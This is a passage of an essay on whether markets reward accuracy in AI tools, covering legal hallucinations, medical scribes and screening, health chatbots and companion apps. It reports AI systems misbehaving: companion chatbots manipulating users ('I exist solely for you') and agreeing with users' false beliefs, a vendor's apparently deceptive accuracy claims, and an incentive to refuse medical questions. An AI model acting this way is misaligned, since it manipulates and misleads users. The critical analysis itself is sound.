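Judges punish the person who signs a faulty filing, whatever tool they used. In United States v. Farris, an April 2026 decision summarised by Vaquill, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. The appeal court warned that errors can occur even with a tool from a reputable legal technology company.

The penalty also depends on how forthcoming the lawyer is afterwards, so courts are rewarding honesty in lawyers rather than in AI products. In Fletcher v. Experian, another appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche, in June 2026, the court ordered two lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that an earlier admission and apology might have earned them a lighter sanction.

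The vendor of a general chatbot loses very little when the chatbot invents a case. Suppose a lawyer who pays $20 a month for one has to pay $3,000 because of an invented case and cancels the subscription. The vendor loses $240 a year from a customer who may be one of several million. Other lawyers who read the ruling usually can't tell which product to avoid, because four out of five entries involving American lawyers don't name one. The opponent notices the error and traces it to a person, but most of the public never learns which vendor's product produced it.

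A specialist vendor has more at stake. All its customers are lawyers, and many of them follow such rulings, so it is embarrassing for the vendor when a ruling names its product. Lawyers increasingly name specialist tools when they explain hallucinations in court, according to Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase*. The vendor gets bad publicity even if some of these lawyers are just looking for someone else to blame.

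Specialist vendors can also sell accuracy as protection. Their prices are a poor guide to the value of that protection, because the same subscription often includes a library of cases and commentary that lawyers would want anyway. PelAIkan is a clearer test because it only checks references. According to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), it checks three documents a month for free and more on paid plans, but that doesn't show how many lawyers pay for it.

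People who can't afford the specialist tools may take the greatest risks. The lawyers in Mata turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription was limited, and Pfefferkorn points out that people representing themselves depend on free or cheap AI. These users have a lot to gain from accuracy but bring vendors little revenue.

### What specialist vendors promised

In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin used archived web pages to compare what vendors once promised with what they say now.

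| Vendor or product | Earlier marketing | Later marketing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LexisNexis | "Hallucination-free" linked citations | "Trustworthy" linked citations |
| CoCounsel | Does not make up facts | Reduces hallucinations, but users should verify everything |
| vLex | "Safeguarding against hallucination" | "Trust but verify" |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free" | No longer uses the phrase |

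Not every vendor overclaimed. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, one of the earliest specialist vendors, had ever promised perfect output. In October 2024, Harvey published a benchmark of its hallucinations, which gave customers more information than a slogan would.

A court sanctioned at least one lawyer who had relied on Lexis's promise. After submitting false citations, the lawyer quoted the company's blog post to the court and said the decision to rely on Lexis+ AI rested on its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered the lawyer to inform the bar. LexisNexis later changed the post's title and removed the opening paragraph the lawyer had quoted. In mid-2025 it also added a notice to its blog saying that externally written posts don't necessarily reflect its views, although one of its own vice presidents had written the post the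 lawyer quoted.

A promise of accuracy gives the vendor a financial reason to keep it only if the buyer can claim money when the promise is broken, such as a refund or the cost of a fine (the section on customer service covers such contracts). An advertisement that the vendor can quietly edit protects the buyer much less. Charlotin notes that sales staff and trainers may have been more optimistic than the websites. One lawyer told a court that Eve, another legal AI vendor, had given his firm several presentations and assured it that safeguards would minimise hallucinations.

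Buyers had little to compare the promises with. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360, that law firms had to work through "a set of marketing claims" and should use their purchasing power to demand public benchmarks. Ho's team had produced one of the few independent comparisons.

### How often legal research tools were wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 200 legal questions to test the vendors' claims and registered their plan before running the experiment. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, then read the answers themselves.

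The legal products used retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind AI search summaries, but searched legal databases instead of the web. This works well for looking up the year of a famous case, but less well when judges have developed a rule over decades, or when a similar-looking case comes from the wrong state or is no longer valid law.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave irrelevant information or gave correct information without a supporting source. The table's figures for Lexis's and Westlaw's incomplete answers, and all those in the last column, are calculated from the published results.

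| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | below 25% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated about equally often across all the questions, but Practical Law matched Lexis+ mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Its complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as Westlaw's. Lawyers who paid for a specialist tool did get some benefit, since all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal library.

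When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis had said in the original blog post that it promised "not perfection" but that every linked citation was free of hallucinations. The answer could meet that narrow standard because Casey is a real case and a link to it would work, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would lose the argument. Westlaw's tool came closer to outright invention when it described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

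According to Charlotin, the vendors objected to the study but could not dispute its main finding, that their products sometimes hallucinated. It also became much harder for them to advertise that retrieval had solved the problem. The study, an outside test that no customer had paid for, seems to have done more to make the advertising honest than several years of sales had.

The error rates are out of date, because the study came out in 2024 and the products have changed several times since. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still said such systems hallucinate at a rate of 17% to 33%. Charlotin calls people who use the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because both specialist tools and general models are now much better. He also says that claims of perfection are "constantly belied by practice", and the Farris case is an example. The gap between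 specialist and general tools may have changed too, since a general assistant can now search for cases before answering. Buyers can't use the old results to judge whether the specialist tool is still worth paying extra for.

### Errors that a lookup cannot find

An invented case is easy to expose by searching for it in a database. A false description of a real case takes much longer to check because someone must read and understand the decision. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* calls the completely invented case the easiest kind of hallucination to catch with verification tools. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

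A dispute over legal fees in Delaware, Leiske v. Kidd, shows how such errors can survive a correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes how the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, used the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise to help write and shorten a brief. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, Rollo's side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. All the cases were real, so both versions would have passed a check that only confirmed the cases existed.

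Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was running its trial of the tool. He had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying them himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally, although his clients won the fee dispute. She did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because it had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

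An opponent in court gains by exposing a mistake in a brief early, but much legal writing never goes through a hostile check. In a contract negotiation, the other side may even gain by leaving a mistake in. Suppose a supplier's lawyer uses AI to draft a ten-year supply contract that should let the supplier raise its price every year, but the draft allows only one increase. The customer's lawyer may not notice, or may notice and say nothing because the clause favors the customer.

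If the clause that lets a supplier raise its price is faulty, the supplier will find out in the second year, when the customer refuses to pay more. Mistakes in other clauses can take longer to surface. A mistake in the rules for a flooded factory matters only if the factory floods. By then the lawyer may have left the firm, or the firm may have switched to another AI tool, so a lawsuit over the clause could cost the lawyer's insurer a great deal without the AI vendor ever hearing about it.

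A vendor that wanted to avoid public embarrassment at the lowest cost would first check that every cited case exists, because a nonexistent case is the error most likely to put the vendor's name in a court order. This check would not improve the supply contract, and it would do little for a brief that misreads real cases. David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, calls court hallucinations "the most obvious kind of AI error" in a post quoted by the Law Gazette.

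### Why sanctions didn't stop it sooner

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected the publicity around Mata to teach other professionals not to make the same mistake, but later called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers' use of AI grew at the same time. Stanford researchers cited by Brinsa estimated that in Santa Clara County, California, the share of lawyers' opening complaints that showed signs of AI help rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If use grows nearly sevenfold while the error rate per document halves, the number of errors still more than triples. The Stanford estimate is uncertain because, on one sample, changing a single detector setting moved the share flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. The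 researchers tried to reduce this problem by calibrating their estimates against documented hallucination cases.

The penalties were also modest compared with the cost of thorough checking. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Confirming that each case exists takes a minute, or $100 in total. Reading each one carefully takes 15 minutes, or $1,500 in total. The median payment in the database is $3,000, so on money alone:

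- confirming that the cases exist pays if it removes at least a 3.3% chance of that penalty (100 ÷ 3,000)
- reading them pays only if it removes at least a 50% chance (1,500 ÷ 3,000)

Real lawyers have other reasons to check, including their reputation, licence and duty to the client, and they can often bill for the reading. But many probably think they are unlikely to be caught, and some courts are lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the majority of a US appeal court only reminded a lawyer to take care after the lawyer filed what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

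Fines best deter people who know they are taking a risk. Many of the lawyers Pfefferkorn studied had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, and others thought a colleague had checked. Some then repeated the mistake while trying to fix it. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opponent's lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. The reply brief contained both an admission of "a serious error" and more invented cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. People representing themselves, who make up most of the American entries, have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of Mata.

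Charlotin told Robert that the decline in 2026 is largely due to better models and tools. If so, vendors did more to reduce false citations than several years of fines on lawyers had. Heavier sanctions may also have helped, as may the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, which now flag invented citations. But the count would also fall if AI tools stopped inventing cases and misdescribed real ones instead, because opponents and judges catch misdescriptions less often.

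## Medicine for clinicians and for the public

Even a potentially deadly medical mistake can be hard to notice. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a cough that he has a cold, when he has early pneumonia. He may recover anyway and never find out. If he gets worse, he will probably think the cold turned into pneumonia, which sometimes happens. The doctor who X-rays him a week later can't tell what he had on the day he asked the chatbot. Most minor illnesses also clear up on their own, so useless advice often seems to work.

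How much a vendor loses from such mistakes depends partly on who the buyer is. Hospitals and screening programmes buy software that helps radiologists read scans. Doctors, their employers or drug advertisers pay for tools that write notes and answer clinical questions. Members of the public can ask a general chatbot, often for free.

### Counting missed cancers

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software, Transpara, sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also helped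 the radiologists look for cancers.

Nobody knows on the day of a scan which cancers the radiologists have missed. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some of these had gone unnoticed on the scan and others had developed since, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains. The researchers could then estimate the share of cancers that screening caught:

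sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers is not. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more.

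No single hospital could have found this out from its own patients. A hospital that screened 10,000 women with each method would expect 15 or 16 interval cancers with AI support and 17 or 18 without, a difference too small to tell from chance. A woman with an interval cancer can't easily tell whether it was already visible on her scan, let alone whether the software was to blame. Counting the errors took more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up. A charity, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for it.

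Software that reads scans also has to satisfy regulators before hospitals can use it. Transpara has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration and a CE mark, which European rules require. Approval sets a minimum standard, but a hospital can't use it to judge which of two approved products misses fewer cancers. A vendor whose product does well in a large trial can show the result to every screening programme it hopes to sell to. Accuracy therefore helps vendors sell their products, even though customers can hardly observe it themselves.

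Hospitals also have a reason to buy AI support to save labour, though. Interim results from the same trial showed that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers rose by less than 20%, which is what a buyer would want to know if it mainly wanted to save labour without losing much accuracy. A sale therefore doesn't show how much the hospital would have paid for better detection alone.

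### How Ontario bought note-writing software

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The clinician should then check, correct and sign the draft. The main attraction is that doctors spend less time typing.

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors that doctors and hospitals could buy from. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows how the agency scored them. The table gives six of the criteria.

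| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

Vendors needed 371 of the 530 points to pass, and no single criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still pass. A vendor with the average 12 points for accuracy could gain only 8 more by making its notes perfectly accurate, while a vendor with no presence in the province could gain up to 159 by establishing one.

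To score accuracy, the agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the recordings contained. All 20 approved products had made mistakes:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
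- 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

Unlike most buyers of AI products, the agency had evidence of these errors before anyone bought the products. It approved them anyway because its scoring rule gave the errors so little weight. Making errors visible therefore isn't enough to make a market reward accuracy if buyers care more about something else.

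Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements that vendors had to meet before scoring already covered these points. But vendors met those requirements by declaring that they did. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future. With only two test recordings, a heavier weight would have made the outcome depend more on luck, but the agency could have solved that problem by using more recordings.

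The results may even have made the products look better than they were. Vendors had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes, but they generated them on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version. The tests also took place before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), and the products have probably improved since. Several doctors who use scribes wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified information was a bigger finding than the hallucinations.

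Ontario's health ministry said it had received no reports of harm to patients from AI note takers, although more than 5,000 doctors were using them, according to ClawdBytes' *Ontario auditors find doctors' AI note takers routinely blow basic facts* (2026). The lack of reports could mean that the note takers are safe, or that nobody traced the harm to a note. A patient who gets the wrong dose because of a mistake in the record will probably blame the doctor or the pharmacy.

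England sets stricter conditions. Since April 2025, NHS England has told hospitals and health professionals to use only AI scribes that vendors have registered as Class I medical devices, and it requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy. Class I is the lowest risk class, though, and makers generally assess such products themselves.

### How often the notes are wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each sentence of the 450 notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors also checked each sentence of the transcripts for relevant information missing from the notes. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or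 treatment.

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained hallucinations. The notes had 29 sentences on average, so even a low rate per sentence can mean frequent errors per note. There were 84 major hallucinations, or about one for every five notes, and 286 major omissions, or about two for every three notes. A vendor's quoted error rate therefore depends heavily on whether the vendor counts sentences or notes.

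Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the set-up. With the same model, a set-up that first broke the consultation into a list of facts produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another that used a template and detailed style rules produced only one. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI and were testing its product, so they had a commercial interest in showing that it could be made safe. But they also showed that a vendor can remove many serious errors by rewriting its instructions to the model, provided it pays doctors to look for them. A hospital can't see those instructions and has to judge the product by its notes.

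Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a scribe in real consultations at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors used it to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them.

| Problem in the draft | Share of notes |
| --- | --- |
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
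| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% |
| Contained an error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |

One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another omitted the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated notes on their own patients, usually a few hours later. If a doctor had forgotten about the fatigue, the omission wouldn't appear in these figures.

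Newer models seem to hallucinate less but still leave things out. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues, in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained hallucinations and 25 contained omissions. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for the Californian notes, because the tasks and definitions differ. But if vendors are responding to complaints, we would expect them to fix hallucinations first. A doctor who reads "the patient has diabetes" may know it is false, but nothing in the summary would alert them to a missing symptom.

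Readers are also more likely to catch an error if it is strange. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how a scribe used by Dutch-speaking cardiologists turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Any reader would notice these. But after a patient talked about having had cancer, the same scribe wrote an instruction to continue chemotherapy, which looks like something a doctor might write. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that another scribe, in a test, recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

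Evidence is mixed on whether AI notes are as good as those doctors write themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human notes contain one error and four omissions on average, and their best set-ups did better. But in a 2026 study by the Veterans Health Administration, human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five simulated visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians without knowing who had written which. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or people wore masks. The clinicians may also have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day, since they knew the notes were for a study.

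NEJM Clinician reports that the study didn't disclose the vendors, so the result is of little use to a hospital choosing a scribe. Published error rates are also hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a paper on how to report such studies, finds hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in the literature on medical summaries. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies had analysed the risks to patients.

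### The accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024).

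The hospitals could hardly have checked the claim. If the rate refers to summaries, a hospital would need to examine about 300,000 of them and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At three minutes each, that would take one doctor 15,000 hours, or seven to eight years of full-time work.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive how it arrived at its figure. Its software picked summaries at random, a second AI used evidence from the medical records to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviewed the flagged ones. This takes far less of a doctor's time than reviewing every selected summary, but the count leaves out any hallucination that the second AI misses. If it missed nine out of ten, the real rate would be ten times the measured one.

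For comparison, the Californian doctors found hallucinations with a risk of serious harm in 9 of 356 drafts, or about 1 in 40. The product and task were different, and Pieces may have defined "severe" more narrowly. But the rates differ by a factor of 2,500, so a buyer should have asked how Pieces defined it.

Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its error rate was accurate, and paid no fine. Under the settlement, whenever it uses accuracy figures in marketing, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about known risks. These terms run for five years, according to Healthcare Dive, although the company can ask to end them after one. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that Pieces may not make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy.

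A state investigator challenged the figure, and there is no sign that a customer had done so first. The hospitals were large professional buyers, but until then they had not penalized Pieces for an implausibly good number. The settlement gives vendors a reason to avoid precise claims they can't support. They can either improve the product or advertise "high-quality notes" without a number, and the second is much cheaper.

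The settlement didn't make the technology unsaleable either. Another Dallas company, Smarter Technologies, later bought Pieces and used its software in a product that connects clinical notes to payment, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. Hospitals can easily measure whether a note gets a bill paid, so the vendor has more reason to record billable details correctly than symptoms that don't affect the bill.

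### OpenEvidence and its advertisers

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions using material from medical journals and associations. More than 40% of US physicians used it by January 2026, when investors valued the company at $12 billion, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. Doctors use it for free, and drug and device companies pay for short video ads that OpenEvidence matches to what a doctor is searching for.

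Losing one doctor costs OpenEvidence much more than the few ad clicks Google loses when a reader leaves. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimated OpenEvidence's annualised revenue at $150 million in November 2025, with 15 million consultations a month. At about 83 cents per consultation, a doctor who asks ten questions a week brings in roughly $430 a year. Asplund's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM* reports that UpToDate, an older reference service, charges hospitals about $500 a seat. An ad-funded vendor such as OpenEvidence therefore loses about as much as a subscription vendor when a doctor gives up on its answers.

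Doctors are also better judges than most readers. They know their field, can open the cited paper and may recognise a wrong dose immediately. But many use the product because they have no time to read. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, says that keeping up with just the top ten journals and changes to guidelines would take a doctor nine hours a day. Between two appointments, a doctor asking about an unfamiliar drug interaction is in much the same position as a patient, though better able to recognise an absurd answer.

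According to Sacra, free access also let the company bypass hospitals' slow purchasing process and grow directly among doctors. A hospital with a good purchasing process might have tested the answers before letting staff rely on them, but Ontario's experience suggests that many hospitals' processes wouldn't have helped much.

Advertising creates a conflict of interest that subscriptions avoid. A drug company that pays to advertise beside questions about a disease would prefer answers that favour its own drug over a cheaper one. A slanted answer would be hard to spot, because it could describe real trials correctly and leave out others. These reports contain no evidence that advertisers have influenced OpenEvidence's answers, and OpenEvidence would risk its reputation with doctors if they did.

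OpenEvidence offers three levels of answer, which take about five seconds, thirty seconds and five minutes. All are free, so we can't tell from their prices how much doctors value a more thorough answer. The company has also given away an AI scribe since August 2025, which undercuts companies that charge for one. A rival that spends more on checking its scribe's notes now has to persuade doctors that the improvement is worth paying for, and few doctors can measure it.

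### Does liability make doctors demanding buyers?

Doctors sign their notes and can be sued if a patient is harmed, so it seems they will insist on accurate tools and vendors will have to provide them. The argument is stronger for doctors than for ordinary chatbot users, because doctors have the training to find errors and can lose their licences. In California, doctors changed at least some words in 85% of the drafts for which the vendor supplied figures.

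Liability gives doctors a reason to check AI-drafted notes, but it doesn't necessarily give vendors a reason to improve them. The doctor remains responsible whichever product wrote the draft, just as judges punish the lawyer who signs a brief.

The financial case for checking also depends on how often mistakes lead to claims. Suppose reading a draft carefully takes two minutes of a doctor's time, worth $5, and 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error. Finding one serious error then costs about $94. If a malpractice claim costs the doctor $300,000, careful reading pays for itself only if more than about one in 3,200 uncorrected serious errors leads to a claim. If insurance covers most of the cost and the doctor loses $30,000, the threshold rises to one in 320. Most errors probably lead to no claim, because another doctor spots them, the patient comes to no harm or nobody traces the harm to the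 note.

Doctors care about their patients, and an error in the record makes their own work harder at the next visit, so most don't decide how carefully to read by estimating their legal costs. Even so, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one Californian doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that difference may come from taste in writing, but it is hard to believe that they all read with the same care.

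Vendors can see these edits, which gives them far better feedback than a search company or a legal AI vendor gets. When a doctor deletes "the patient has diabetes", the vendor can count the correction without waiting for a complaint. But the vendor can't tell a perfect note from an unread one, because neither has edits. About 15% of the drafts went unedited, and a vendor counting edits would treat each of them as a complete success. Training the product to reduce edits would teach it to avoid the errors doctors catch, but also to write notes that doctors feel comfortable leaving alone, which rewards fluency. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend watching for notes with no edits as well as notes with many.

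Checking old notes against what people said would distinguish the two, but that requires a recording. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, claims that recordings and transcripts are not kept because they could be used in lawsuits. If that is common, liability can make errors harder to find, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

Besides the clinician, only the patient heard the conversation. Shelley Spence, Ontario's auditor general, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that she had warned her own doctor about the AI scribe in use at her appointment. She had just audited 20 AI scribes, so she knew more about them than most patients do.

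So doctors are more demanding than the public, but mostly about errors they notice within a few hours of seeing the patient. To catch other errors, a hospital would have to sample notes itself. In the Californian pilot, doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form for each note, not counting the time spent reading the note, so regular sampling is practical. Still, most of the doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to rate, despite repeated reminders.

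### Chatbots and people's own symptoms

About one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether this helps. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms. Participants had to name the medical conditions that might be responsible and choose what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

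Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. For most people, that was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When given a full scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average. But much of that information did not reach the participants.

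| Cases where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next. Only 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

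Part of the loss came from what participants left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message lacked important information. Participants often didn't know what mattered, and a doctor would have asked. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

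The rest of the loss shows how poorly people tell right medical answers from wrong ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% would have been correct, so their judgement added less than five percentage points. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

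People who can't tell which of two suggestions is right also can't tell which of two chatbots is right more often, so the public is less likely to reward accuracy. These people can still judge how clear and reassuring an answer is. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* surveyed about 125 patients at one clinic. Those who had asked chatbots about their condition rated the answers higher for comprehensibility than for accuracy. Patients trusted a chatbot's recommendation much less than a doctor's, but they trusted a doctor who used a chatbot about as much as one who didn't, evidently because they expect the doctor to check the chatbot's answers.

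The participants in the experiment weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Better questions from a model could also recover some of the missing information. But the 2024 models could already identify the conditions 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone could add very little.

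The comparison group's advantage may also have shrunk. Its members mostly searched the web in the autumn of 2024, and many health searches now produce an AI summary. These summaries share some of the chatbots' problems, since the reader still chooses which symptoms to type in.

A vendor worried about lawsuits could avoid answering medical questions by telling everyone to see a doctor, leaving patients and the health service to bear the cost of unnecessary appointments. Bean and colleagues suggest that developers may have this incentive, but they did not find that chatbot users rated their cases as significantly more urgent than other participants did. Every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

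Vendors' models can also score well on tests that leave out real people. The models typically reached the 60% pass mark on medical licensing exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on these questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard.

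Testing with real people is inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although they also needed seven doctors to write and check the scenarios. A vendor that published such a test would have to advertise a success rate of perhaps 35%, while a rival could advertise 95% for the same model by testing it without participants.

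## Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance, role-play and emotional support. On apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, a language model plays a character, such as a cartoon hero, a mentor or a partner the user has designed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

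### What truth means in a companion

People rarely ask companion chatbots for facts such as when a museum opened. The statements that matter are about the chatbot itself, the user and the history they share. Many of these are fiction that the user asked for. A chatbot that says "I am four hundred years old" in a vampire story it is writing with the user deceives nobody. False statements become a problem when the user sincerely wants to know something, or acts on the answer outside the story.

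| Subject | A dishonest reply | Would the user notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the chatbot is | It claims to be human when someone seriously asks | Usually, because the vendor advertises an AI |
| What it feels | It claims to need the user | Hardly ever, because the user has no way to check |
| What the user believes | It agrees that the user's colleagues are plotting against them | Rarely, because the user already believes it |
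| What they have shared | It recalls a conversation that never happened | Often, because the user was there |

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) quotes a reply from a real app that begins "I exist solely for you, remember?" This is false whether or not the model has feelings, because the same model is talking to many other people. Researchers disagree about whether a language model could feel anything, so an honest system would express doubt about its feelings.

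Vendors have a good reason to prevent invented memories, since the user can spot one immediately and knows which app produced it. They have much less reason to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user's false belief. A user who enjoys the agreement won't complain, and private chats have no outside check like the compiler that checks code or the opposing lawyer who checks a legal filing.

### How companion apps earn money

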